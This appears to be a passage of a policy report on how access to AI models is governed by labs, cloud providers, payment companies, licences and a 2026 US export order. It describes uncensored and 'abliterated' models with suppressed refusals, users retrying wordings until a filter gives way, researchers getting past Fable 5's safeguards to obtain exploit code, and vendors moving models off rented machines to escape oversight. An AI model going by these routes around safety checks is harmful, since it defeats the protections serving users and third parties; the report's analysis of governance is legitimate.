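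The rule probably hurts law-abiding companies the most. A majority-Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore that tells Anthropic who owns it loses access to Claude, while a competitor that buys through a reseller keeps some version of it. The honest firm may not suffer much, since it can use a Chinese model or perhaps OpenAI's, but Anthropic loses a customer whose identity it knew and whose traffic it could have monitored.

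## Sexual content and anonymous chat: Venice.ai, companion apps and the payment companies

An adult in Ohio meets the labs' country and ownership rules but may still find that neither ChatGPT nor Claude will write erotica. Other firms sell it, and many also promise to keep no record of the conversation. A firm that runs open-weight models can do this without a lab's permission, but it still needs a way to take payments, and payment companies can be stricter about sexual content than OpenAI's usage policies are.

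### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's usage policies, unlike Google's and Anthropic's, contain no general ban on sexual material for adults. But OpenAI still restricts what ChatGPT itself will write, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September. A vendor that rents an OpenAI model could therefore follow the rules and still get refusals.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would loosen ChatGPT's limits. The company delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reports that OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and of emotional attachment to a chatbot. In September the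 mode still had no launch date.

Checking users' ages was a large part of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If all of them had gone through the check, about 12 million would have passed as adults. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

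OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by requiring an identity document whenever the age estimate was uncertain. That would also have stopped many adults whose age the software underestimates, or who don't want to link a passport to their use of erotica. Some of them would have gone to a service that requires no proof of age.

Even a perfect age check helps only if the product for younger users is safe. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that guardrails OpenAI had promised weren't working properly.

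Elon Musk's xAI has been more willing to enter this market. In 2025 it added a flirtatious animated companion to its chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 it limited image generation to paying users after people had used Grok to make fake sexually explicit images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two days of that change. Dozens of obscure products would be harder to block than one famous one because a government would have to find them first.

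If OpenAI revived its adult mode, the specialist firms would probably lose many ordinary customers. ChatGPT already has those customers, and its models are better than most that a small firm can run. The specialists would keep people who won't prove their age, people who don't want erotica in the same account as their work, and anyone whose requests OpenAI still refused, including people seeking sexual material about children. As with trusted access for security workers, the specialists would end up with a riskier mix of customers.

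### Venice.ai and its competitors

Venice.ai is a general chat service that also generates images, video and code. Venice complains on its website that the major AI providers store what people write and "restrict what you're permitted to know". People can use Venice without an account, and the paid plan costs $18 a month, according to *Venice AI Review 2026*. *Venice AI Review 2026* presents sexual content as a side effect of the company's opposition to censorship rather than its main business.

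Venice adds few limits of its own. Dataconomy describes a "Safe Venice" mode that paying users can turn off, after which the main restrictions are the ones in the models Venice offers. The same story request could therefore get a full draft from one model and a refusal from another.

A chat's privacy depends on which of Venice's four modes the customer uses. In Anonymous mode, Venice hides the customer's identity, but the company that runs the model may keep the prompt. Someone who mentions an employer, a town and an unusual illness in a long conversation may still be identifiable. Private mode relies on contracts and on servers that don't retain data.

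The other two modes depend less on trust. One runs the model in a sealed-off part of the computer's hardware, which is meant to keep out even the server's owner. The other also encrypts the prompt on the customer's device, and only a verified sealed-off system can decrypt it. These protections are much stronger than a promise not to look, but a customer who knows only that Venice is "private" may not realise that the Anonymous mode lacks them.

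Many people want this kind of privacy for reasons unrelated to sex or refusals. In *Your AI Privacy Toolkit*, Caplan (2026) recommends removing personal details from documents before giving them to a chatbot, and suggests three free private chat services. Venice's claim that it "stands alone among its peers" is therefore out of date. Private services that keep ordinary safeguards could attract customers who chose Venice for privacy and didn't care about fewer refusals.

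Venice has competitors that advertise fewer refusals. Unbottled.ai's *Uncensored AI Chat* offers 128 models, though only 15 are uncensored or altered to refuse less, and lets guests try them without signing up. Orrevan's *Private Intelligence* advertises ten models with "no filters", starting at $0.30 per million tokens.

Orrevan's strongest model, Abliterated Large V2, costs $4.50 per million tokens sent and $7.50 per million received. Its name is nearly the same as that of Abliteration.ai's main model, and both prices are exactly one and a half times what the reseller NanoGPT charged for Abliteration.ai's large model in August. Orrevan may be reselling that model at a 50% markup. If so, it would be sending customers' prompts from its servers in Frankfurt to an American startup that, in May, was forwarding prompts to OpenAI's moderation service. Customers who chose Orrevan to avoid filters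 and American AI companies might not avoid either.

### What companion apps know about their users

A companion app gives the user a character to talk to over months or years, often as a friend or romantic partner. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, is among the best known. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in early 2023 that it had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. Sexual roleplay was among the paid features.

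In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check. Luka removed erotic roleplay that month. Many users were distressed because a character they regarded as a partner had suddenly begun to reject them. They had chosen a specialist firm but still lost the feature overnight, as they might have if a lab had changed its model. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The Italian authority fined the company €5 million in 2025.

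These apps also store information that is unusually damaging if it leaks. In September 2024 a hacker broke into Muah.AI, which sells AI girlfriends, and exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with users' image requests. Some people had signed up with addresses that contained their real names, so a blackmailer could connect them to their requests.

If Muah.AI had not kept its users' prompts, the breach would have exposed far less. But outsiders would also not have learned that many of the prompts described the sexual abuse of children.

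Orrevan encrypts messages before storing them. This helps if a thief copies the database, but not if the thief also gets the keys. Orrevan's servers must also handle readable text long enough to answer it, so customers still have to trust the company.

### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai is a website where people share open-weight models that generate images. They can also make images on Civitai's computers, paying with an on-site currency called Buzz. By April 2024, the site received 23.2 million visits a month, according to LA Weekly, and had become a popular place to make sexual deepfakes. The labs that had published the underlying models couldn't switch off the copies on Civitai's servers. But Civitai's payment processors, which handle its card payments under rules set largely by card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, could stop customers from paying.

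In January 2025, Civitai's payment processors told it to remove all sexual material or lose their services, according to Civitai (2025). Civitai tried narrower restrictions that spring, banning depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped people from earning money on content that resembled real people and made that content harder to find.

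These concessions didn't satisfy the card processor, which gave notice that it would stop service on 23 May and then stopped a day early without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users to expect card payments to return the following month.

Later in May, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. It told users that specialist payment companies required the ban before they would continue talks, and it also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site had been a critical resource for people making sexual images without the subject's consent. 404 Media's reporting on this abuse had not been enough to bring about the ban without pressure from payment companies.

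Even so, card payments did not return in June. Civitai turned to gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency, and the number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some customers may have stopped buying because they disliked the new content rules, but Civitai blames the decline on the loss of ordinary payment methods.

In October 2025 Civitai regained card payments by turning Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content, into a standalone platform. The platform had its own currency, which customers could buy by card through Stripe. Civitai also barred people from spending free Buzz, which they earned by using the site, on sexual images. In April 2026 it made civitai.com the clean site and moved mature content to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* reports that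 the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency, though Sogni competes with Civitai and so has a reason to stress the inconvenience.

Paying with cryptocurrency is inconvenient, though. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) describes a fault that sometimes hid the minimum amount on the cryptocurrency deposit page. Customers who sent less than the minimum couldn't get their money back, whereas card customers can dispute a charge with their bank.

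Both sites were still running in November 2026. That month Civitai began letting creators give a model one title, description and cover image on civitai.com and another on civitai.red. Software checks the civitai.com listing for mature content. This keeps sexual pictures off the site that takes card payments, but the two listings share the same files and downloads.

The payment companies' pressure had mixed results. The ban on imitating real people addressed a serious harm to people who had never agreed to appear in the images. But card payments returned because the site moved its sexual content to a second address, not because of the ban, so another site might reasonably conclude that such a move is more profitable than removing the worst content.

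### Why payment companies police content

Civitai's users couldn't easily avoid its restrictions by moving to a similar site. In July 2025 its competitor Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity AI models because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Someone a lab turns away can look for another model, but the sites that offer one may depend on the same few card networks.

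Payment companies also put pressure on sites outside AI. In September 2026 pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists, suspended creators over sexual and violent fiction, some of it years old. The site publicly blamed "concerns raised by payment processors", Amber V (2026) reports in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*. On 27 November it stopped taking Mastercard payments for creators of adults-only work but still took Visa, JCB and American Express, according to DoNews' *pixiv FANBOX暂停万事达卡支付成年向内容赞助* (2026), a brief written by a language model.

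Payment companies have legal reasons to be cautious. In July 2026 an American federal judge ruled that Visa must face new allegations that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites, according to McGrady (2026), in *Court*. The ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. This kind of legal risk can make a small adult site unattractive as a customer, because the site brings in little revenue. If a card network earned a tenth of a cent on each dollar of sales, a site with $10 million in yearly sales would bring in $10,000, which wouldn't pay for many hours of a lawyer's time.

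Large companies also have more bargaining power with payment companies. The game shop Itch.io said it had "limited ability to push back" compared with its much bigger competitor Valve, according to PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'*. OpenAI might therefore get terms for an adult mode that Civitai couldn't get for similar material. If it did, payment companies would be protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, intentionally or not.

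Payment processors can also judge some businesses more easily than others. Civitai displays much of its content in public galleries, where a processor can look at it. Venice's text chats are private, and the company tries not to keep them, so a processor could read Venice's advertising and terms but would have trouble finding out what customers write. Enforcement is therefore likely to fall hardest on firms whose content is visible, even if worse things happen in private chats elsewhere.

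App stores have less power over these firms than payment companies do. Apple and Google bar pornographic apps from their stores, but customers can open the same service in a web browser. A firm removed from a store finds it harder to reach new customers but can still charge its existing ones.

### Keeping children out

The firms' most important safety task is to block sexual material about minors. Civitai's record suggests that pressure from suppliers helps. In December 2023 the cloud company OctoML stopped working with Civitai over concerns that users were making images that could count as child pornography. Civitai introduced a safeguard that month. When its software detected a sexual word or theme in a request, it added an instruction steering the model away from depicting children, and users couldn't turn this off, 404 Media reported.

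A safeguard that must first detect a request can miss one written in coded language. It also works only on Civitai's own computers, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the extra instruction. Civitai has since promised to test its own models for this kind of abuse and to take reports from users.

Civitai also gave a safety reason for ending free sexual images. It said that bad actors used free credits to try one wording after another until something got past its filters. Charging for each attempt should discourage that. But card companies' refusal to handle payments for the mature site has made its customers harder to trace, because investigators can get a name from a card payment but often can't from cryptocurrency.

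These firms do less than OpenAI to keep children off their services. Neither Venice nor Unbottled.ai requires an account for a first conversation, so a 14-year-old whom ChatGPT has correctly identified as a child could start using either within a minute. Venice's default safe mode offers some protection, and the $18 fee to turn it off works as a crude age check because many younger teenagers don't have a payment card.

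On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Tools like this could help small firms, which can't easily build a good detector themselves. A service that encrypts prompts on the customer's device would have to run the detector there or inside the sealed-off hardware, because its ordinary servers never receive the unencrypted text.

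## Cloud and licence terms: what a vendor accepts when it rents or downloads a model

A vendor that rents Claude through a cloud company accepts terms from both Anthropic and the cloud company. If it runs an open-weight model on rented computers instead, it accepts the cloud company's terms and the lab's licence for the model. If it runs that model on its own machines, it accepts only the licence.

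### A lab's model, rented through a cloud company

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many labs through a service called Bedrock, but it isn't the seller of all of them. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, so a vendor that uses Claude there has a contract with Anthropic. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and a vendor that uses one accepts the licence published with it.

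The Claude contract, dated August 2025, is a version of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms. The vendor must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and what it uses Claude for. Anthropic can suspend the service if it reasonably believes that the vendor or any of its users has broken the usage policy, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice. It can also end the contract for no reason with 30 days' notice.

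AWS (2025) has its own responsible AI policy for AI services, which forbids unlawful tracking, deliberate circumvention of safety filters, and the use of AI to "perform a lethal function in a weapon" without human authorisation or control. A vendor whose product helps make consequential decisions, such as medical diagnoses or hiring, must assess the risks and add suitable human oversight.

None of these terms gives AWS or Anthropic a right to inspect a vendor's records at its office. The closest provision to an audit is in the AWS service terms, where AWS (2026) reserves the right to ask for materials that would verify compliance, including copies of the software the vendor gives its users. AWS may also suspend a Bedrock customer that doesn't answer questions about a suspected violation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

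A cloud company can set stricter rules than the lab whose model it hosts. A 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services bans erotic and romantic chatbots, along with sexually explicit content in general. A companion app that complies with OpenAI's looser policy could still lose access to its model if it rents the model through Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft also requires vendors to test their applications continuously, control inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report abuse. A toy maker on Azure would therefore have explicit duties beyond providing the card number and email address that most labs requested from PIRG's invented toy company.

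Google's general cloud rules are shorter. They forbid illegal activity, fraud, malware and attempts to evade filters, and customers must not let their own users do these things either. Anthropic's commercial terms also apply to Claude on Google Cloud.

### Who can read the prompts

Anthropic's ability to check whether a vendor follows its rules depends on which cloud the vendor chose.

When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed with AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By October, AWS no longer shared customers' content with any lab, and its own staff did the human review that Anthropic requires, according to AWS's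 *Data retention*. Customers that have set their accounts to keep no data get an error when they try to use Fable 5.

Google Cloud says customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must still share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. On Azure, Anthropic runs Claude itself and processes the data, though Microsoft says customers with highly sensitive work can arrange for Anthropic to keep none of their data.

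AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes prompts outside AWS, in a location it chooses. A vendor could easily confuse this product with Claude on Bedrock, which keeps prompts inside AWS.

The clouds also treat OpenAI's models differently.

| Cloud | What it keeps from OpenAI's closed models | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
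| Google Cloud, for the Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated tools from Google and the lab, then Google staff if needed |
| Azure | A sample, if there are signs of abuse and a person needs to review it | AI models first, then Microsoft staff if needed |

Some customers can get exemptions. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review, although automated checks may continue. If those checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer or ask it to accept human review again. On Google Cloud, an exemption for the models in the table requires the lab's approval. AWS has exempted some large customers from Fable 5 data retention, but only until 31 December 2026.

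On Bedrock, Anthropic relies on AWS to notice most breaches. AWS is allowed to tell a lab how a customer uses the lab's model, but not to share the content. Anthropic might learn that a vendor sends a million requests a day, but not that they are all about the movements of the same 500 people. AWS staff would have to notice that in the traffic and recognise it as a breach of Anthropic's policy.

### Terms for the vendor's own customers

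A contract normally binds only the parties that agreed to it. If a police force misuses a product built on Claude, Anthropic has a contract with the vendor but perhaps none with the police. Labs and cloud companies have several ways of dealing with this.

Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) treats anything that a vendor permits or helps its users to do as the vendor's own act. The vendor must immediately suspend any user it learns has broken the rules. It must also ensure that users comply, but the agreement doesn't specify how closely it must monitor them. A vendor that doesn't store prompts, such as Abliteration.ai, will seldom learn of violations that require it to suspend a user.

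Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, asks for more. Under Microsoft's published terms for Azure models, a vendor using the lab's models must bind its users to an enforceable agreement that protects the lab at least as well as the original terms do. The vendor must also monitor for abuse, filter or review the images for unlawful content, and cut off any user the lab reasonably suspects of breaking the agreement. This is a full flow-down term, and it has the same weakness as Anthropic's terms with Palantir, because the vendor has to enforce it against a paying customer.

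Microsoft also names xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs as third-party beneficiaries, so they can enforce their own terms against a vendor even though the vendor's contract is with Microsoft. Meta could sue a vendor for using Azure's copy of Llama in espionage, even if Microsoft preferred to keep the vendor as a customer. The clause does not give Meta a contract with the vendor's own customers. Microsoft's terms for Mistral's models contain no such clause.

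A lab can avoid some of these difficulties by getting the end customer to agree to its policy directly. Anthropic does this in a 2025 version of its terms for American government agencies that buy Claude from the reseller Carahsoft. The agency and its users must comply with Anthropic's usage policy.

A company that sues a vendor for breaking these terms might not recover much money. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock exclude most indirect losses and limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a vendor spent $60,000 on Claude in that time and used it for forbidden surveillance, it would owe Anthropic at most $60,000 for the breach. The limit doesn't apply when an outsider sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy. The vendor must then defend Anthropic and cover the full cost. AWS has a similar arrangement.

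Terms like these do more to protect the supplier from lawsuits than to protect the public from the vendor. In practice, a vendor has most reason to fear losing access to the model. Anthropic can also ask a court to order a vendor to stop, but most disputes go to private arbitration.

### An open-weight model on rented computers

If a vendor installs Z.ai's GLM on ordinary computers rented from AWS, the AWS customer agreement still makes the vendor responsible for its users and lets AWS suspend the vendor. But AWS's responsible AI policy covers AI services and models that AWS provides, so it probably doesn't cover a model that the vendor supplies.

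That leaves the acceptable use policy, which applies to every AWS service. AWS (2021) forbids six kinds of activity:

- breaking the law or committing fraud
- violating other people's rights
- encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm
- promoting child sexual exploitation or abuse
- attacking computers, networks or their users
- sending spam

AWS's list of forbidden uses is older than ChatGPT and doesn't mention weapons, surveillance or sexual content for adults. It also doesn't require a model to refuse anything, so a vendor could run a reduced-refusal model on rented AWS computers for authorised security testing and break the policy only if someone used the model for a forbidden purpose. AWS's responsible AI policy does ban circumventing safety filters, but it applies to the AI services AWS provides, not to a model the vendor supplies.

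AWS also sees much less when a vendor runs a model on a rented machine. It promises not to access customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law. Bedrock's abuse detection doesn't check the prompts, because they go to software that the vendor installed. AWS might notice an unusual amount of network traffic or receive a complaint from a victim, but it would have little reason to know that the machine was running GLM.

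If AWS finds prohibited content, it normally gives the customer two business days to remove it before acting. It can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services. A suspended vendor that has kept a copy of the model's weights can move them to another cloud company, but a vendor that Anthropic has suspended can't do the same with Claude.

An open-weight model comes with more rules if AWS runs it than if the vendor does. A vendor that uses Qwen through AWS's Bedrock service must follow AWS's responsible AI policy, and AWS may scan its traffic automatically. A vendor that downloads Qwen and runs it on an ordinary rented machine avoids both the policy and the scanning. Alibaba, which trained Qwen, takes no part in the monitoring in either case.

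AWS also requires customers to obey the licences of any software they run, so breaking Meta's Llama licence on a rented machine would also break the AWS terms. AWS is unlikely to look for such breaches, but Meta could complain to AWS, which would be quicker than suing the vendor.

### What the licences allow

A vendor that runs a model on its own machines is bound by only one of these contracts, the licence. Z.ai reportedly publishes GLM's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work. Its only flow-down term is that copies must include the copyright notice and licence text. It has no list of forbidden uses and no provision for audits or suspension. If GLM-5.3 carries this licence, Abliteration.ai didn't need Z.ai's permission to suppress the model's refusals and charge for the result.

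Meta's terms for Llama are much more restrictive. The version Microsoft publishes for Azure customers forbids them from using Llama, or allowing others to use it, for anything related to the military, warfare, nuclear industries or espionage. A company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission. Companies based mainly in the European Union can't use the Llama models that handle images as well as text. Vendors must display the words "Built with Llama".

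Meta's licence for downloaded Llama models has similar restrictions. Since Llama 3.2, its acceptable use policy has also forbidden users to remove the model's safety measures, so making a reduced-refusal version of a recent Llama breaches the terms. Meta can make exceptions, and in November 2024 it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban on military use. EdgeRunner didn't need an exception, because it built on OpenAI and Mistral models released under the Apache licence, which is also permissive.

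A restrictive licence is hard to enforce against someone who has already downloaded the model. Meta has to find out about the breach, identify the user and go to court. It can then end the user's rights under the licence and demand that they delete their copies. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers model weights at all, because an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which would be harder to enforce against someone who got a copy from a friend and never agreed to its terms.

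A vendor that sells under its own name would probably still comply with the licence, because its customers' lawyers may check it before a purchase, while anonymous users have much less to lose by breaking it.

Sites that host models could add their own restrictions, but they don't seem to object to a model just because it refuses fewer requests. Hugging Face lists thousands of altered models, and people have shared altered versions of Llama there since 2024, apparently without much interference from Meta. Civitai banned models that imitate real people, largely because payment companies pressured it. Removing a model from a site mostly makes it harder for beginners to find.

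### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Even a cloud company with clear rules and a large legal department may not know that a customer is breaking its terms. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that its own review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

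Microsoft opened a second review after the article appeared. It examined its own business records, including accounts, emails and internal messages, but not the recordings, because it had promised customers not to access their content. The records supported parts of the article, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept some of its business with the Israeli military and continued its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks.

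Microsoft made its decision seven weeks after the article. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of publication and planned to transfer them to AWS. If the unit did so, it lost some useful Microsoft services but kept the archive.

AWS's acceptable use policy might not have been much of an obstacle for Israel. It forbids customers to violate other people's rights, which arguably covers recording an entire population's calls, but it doesn't mention mass surveillance. Israel may also have had better terms than an ordinary customer, since a government with a billion-dollar budget can negotiate clauses that a ten-person vendor accepts as written. In October 2025 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents, that Israel's large cloud contract with Google and Amazon prevented the companies from suspending Israeli agencies, even for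 breaking the companies' standard terms.

The journalists had sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. A smaller vendor doing something similar for an obscure police department might never attract that kind of attention.

### One police-surveillance tool, three routes

Imagine a vendor that sells a tracking tool to police in an American city. The tool combines street-camera footage, number-plate records and location data bought from phone apps. An officer types in a name, and a language model describes where that person went over the past month. Suppose local law allows this without a warrant.

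If the vendor rents Claude through Bedrock, it will probably run up against Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance, which Anthropic refused to relax for some federal law enforcement contractors in 2025. AWS forbids only unlawful tracking, so its rule wouldn't stop this product, but AWS does require suitable human oversight if the police use the product to decide whom to arrest.

Azure would be a worse choice for the vendor. Microsoft forbids persistently tracking individuals without their valid consent, even where the law allows it, and the people in the database haven't consented.

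The vendor then replaces Claude with GLM on computers rented from AWS. The tool does the same thing for the same officers, but Anthropic's policy no longer applies and nobody scans the prompts. AWS could still suspend the vendor if a court ruled the tracking illegal or AWS decided it violated people's rights. Once the vendor moves the model to its own machines, AWS can no longer cut off the tool.

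| | Claude through Bedrock | GLM on computers rented from AWS | GLM on the vendor's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's forbidden uses | Apply to the vendor and the police | None under the MIT licence | None under the MIT licence |
| AWS rules for AI services | Apply | Probably don't apply | Don't apply |
| General AWS rules | Apply | Apply | Don't apply |
| Automated scanning of prompts | AWS may do it | None | None |
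| Duty to suspend users who break the rules | Yes | Yes | None |
| Who can cut off the model | Anthropic or AWS | AWS | No supplier |

Amazon has a moratorium on police departments using the face comparison feature of its Rekognition service in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. The moratorium applies to Rekognition, so if the vendor wanted to add face matching, it could install other software on a rented AWS computer, if that software's licence allowed it. If the vendor had built the tool on Llama instead of GLM, Meta might argue that secretly tracking people is espionage, though the vendor could reply that the word doesn't usually describe what a city police force does.

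If the vendor runs the model on its own machines, no supplier can inspect its work, and because the city pays by invoice, card companies can't pressure the vendor either. The city can still write conditions into its contract, such as a log of every search and a yearly audit by someone outside the police. A police department that chose this vendor to avoid Anthropic's restrictions is unlikely to ask for new ones, so the city council would probably have to insist on them.

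## The June 2026 export order and the laws that reach a vendor

A vendor that obeys all its contracts can still lose access to its model in an evening if the government orders the lab to withdraw it. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

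### What the Commerce Department ordered

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it used to do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. They usually concern particular buyers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, but the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign buyer.

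Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the models to any "'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The term covers companies incorporated abroad and nearly everyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter barred Anthropic from sending the models out of the United States, between foreign countries or from one holder to another within a foreign country. The letter also barred Anthropic from releasing them to a foreign person in the United States, which the law calls a deemed export. If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled technology to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats that as an export to France. Anthropic therefore had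 to block its foreign employees from using the models or risk criminal and civil penalties.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block foreigners without blocking everyone else too.

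The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If those tests are right, attackers could still get almost everything the order denied them from other models. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order.

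Commerce still had some reason to worry, because officials who have seen one way past a filter can't tell in three days whether a variation would release the much stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model. That would justify a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker argument for a rule that made no distinction between a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

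Commerce allowed the less restricted model, Mythos 5, to return first. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable for another five days despite its heavier safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

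### What happened to the vendors

Lutnick addressed the letter only to Anthropic, but vendors that rented its models were affected the same day. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 9 June, then suspended the model throughout Copilot on 12 June and apologised. Older Claude models kept working, and programmers could choose another model from the menu.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic could have checked nationality. In its complaint, Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also claims a contractual right to Fable 5 and describes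 the model as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Legion lost access to the newest model for nearly three weeks through no fault of its own. But "existential" is a strong word for that loss, since the model had been on sale for only three days and Legion could presumably go back to whichever Claude model it had used before. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with little to block.

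The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time. Vendors that rented Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back a little later than Anthropic's direct customers, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A legal software company whose customers are law firms could add these checks, though doing so would be tedious. Venice.ai, which lets people chat without opening an account, would have to give up much of what it sells.

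A similar letter to Anthropic could not stop a vendor from running its own copy of GLM. The episode therefore gave companies that no lab had refused a reason to keep an open-weight model ready, which Hugging Face recommended a month later.

### Is an answer an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, let it require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give that concern some factual basis, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person,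 whatever the country or purpose.

Both grounds also require an export. If a student in Toronto asks Fable 5 to explain a lease, the student receives a 300-word answer. The model's weights stay on a server in Virginia, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported Fable 5.

BIS's past guidance suggests that it hasn't. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software over the internet isn't an export if the provider doesn't transfer the source code or underlying technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that a technology isn't "released" merely because someone could access it, since that doesn't reveal the technology. A customer who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code.

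Commerce might answer that customers can copy a model without seeing its weights, by collecting enough of its answers to train another one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares it with reverse engineering. When someone in the United States gives a foreigner a finished program, BIS doesn't count it as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from the program. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

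The comparison may understate how practical distillation is for a company that can collect 151 million exchanges, as Alibaba allegedly did. But that would be a reason to control bulk users rather than the student in Toronto.

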